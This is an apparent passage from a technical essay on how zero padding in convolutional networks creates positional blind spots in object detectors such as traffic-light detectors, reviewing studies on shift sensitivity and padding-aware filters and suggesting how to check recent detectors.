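An engineer could have discovered the blind spot without looking inside the detector, by sliding a light across an image and recording the scores. Alsallakh and colleagues ran this test to confirm their explanation. But it reveals the blind spot only if the light moves in the right direction and in small enough steps.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, built a tool that tests traffic-light detectors with altered photographs. It adds rain or fog and changes the lights' colours and positions. The altered images lowered the detectors' AP by 39.8 per cent, so the tool is good at exposing weaknesses. But it moves lights only sideways, by the width of their boxes, to keep them in realistic places, so no light would enter or leave a horizontal blind band.

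A test can also be too coarse to reveal a blind spot. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed AP separately for five nested zones of COCO's images. For the medium YOLOv5, it was 46.7 in the central zone and 36.0 in the outermost one, which covers 36 per cent of the image. To test whether position itself was responsible, they cut out 14,976 objects and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. Their detector did no better in the middle cell than in the others. They concluded that objects near the edges of photographs look different from those in the middle, and that position hardly matters. That may be true of their detector on average, but a nine-cell grid could easily miss a blind band a few dozen pixels high.

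Even a well-designed sliding test would not have revealed the cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw detections appear and disappear as they slid objects across photographs, but could only list possible reasons, including pooling and non-maximum suppression.

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) shifted COCO's photographs by at most one pixel and selected the best and worst shift for each. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN's AP ranged from 55.7 to 62.1, and the ranges for two other detectors were 5.1 and 8.1 points wide. These are extremes, since a real camera would rarely produce the worst shift every time. They then tried remedies for several suspected causes, but none removed the problem. Blurring the feature maps before shrinking them, a remedy for aliasing, narrowed the range by about 30 per cent. Computing boxes at more closely spaced positions narrowed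 the 8.1-point range to 7.6 points.

An engineer who knew only that the detector missed lights in one band would probably have added training images with lights there, and that might have worked. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) reports that networks that sharpen images learned to compensate for errors near the edges with every kind of padding tested. The overall error was slightly higher with zero padding, perhaps because compensating used up some of the network's capacity.

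The results of a sliding test apply only to the detector tested, but Alsallakh and colleagues' explanation also applied to classifiers unrelated to traffic lights. It also showed how to change the images given to those classifiers.

### Filters that detect the border

Padding can also help a network, because a line of zeros marks where the image ends. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies zero padding as the main source of a CNN's information about position. Without padding, the network VGG did much worse at labelling every pixel and at finding the most noticeable objects. That comparison exaggerates how much information about position helps, because removing the padding also greatly reduces the influence of pixels near the edges. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared kinds of padding and found that zeros supply more information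 about position than mirrored, repeated or circular values.

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for individual filters that had learned to detect the border. They searched three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). They compared each filter's activations along each edge of the map with those in the middle, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

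An ordinary edge filter would also stand out in this comparison, because a row of zeros next to a bright area looks like an edge. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using only the most extreme activations from the middle of the map. They counted a filter as padding-aware if the statistic was above 0.5 in both comparisons. They found 81 such filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2 per cent of the filters examined. The number depends heavily on the threshold, and lowering it to 0.4 raises the count in ResNet-50 to 193.

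To see what the padding-aware filters do, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched the 81 in ResNet-50 to a form of mirror padding, without retraining the network. Average confidence fell by 9 per cent for drums and rose by 10 per cent for cheetahs. Switching 81 randomly chosen filters from the same layers had little effect on most classes. Even among the 5,000 photographs whose outputs changed most, switching the padding-aware filters changed the predicted class in only 67.

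The researchers warn that a row of zeros anywhere in an image could activate these filters and make the network unpredictable, but they report no experiment on this. They found no padding-aware filters in the first layer of any of the three networks, and only that layer receives the image directly. They also leave open how such filters affect object detectors.

### Padding in current detectors

Zero padding is still the most common method, according to *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), which uses CNNs to simulate physical processes. A literature search found no study of whether YOLO26 or other recent detectors have blind bands.

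YOLO26 is worth checking for a similar blind spot because it may use padding unevenly. It usually takes images 640 pixels wide, and halving the width five times produces maps 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20 positions wide. If the halving layers use filters three positions wide, with one column of zeros on each side of the input, all five use the padding on one side only.

Adding a pixel to the image, as Alsallakh and colleagues did for the classifiers, would prevent the detector's neck from stacking the coarsest map with the next finer one. A 641-pixel image gives maps 321, 161, 81, 41 and 21 positions wide, and doubling 21 gives 42, not 41. Mirror padding avoids this problem because it leaves the map sizes unchanged. Before making the repair, an engineer could check for the fault by running the detector on a blank image and looking for lines in its feature maps.
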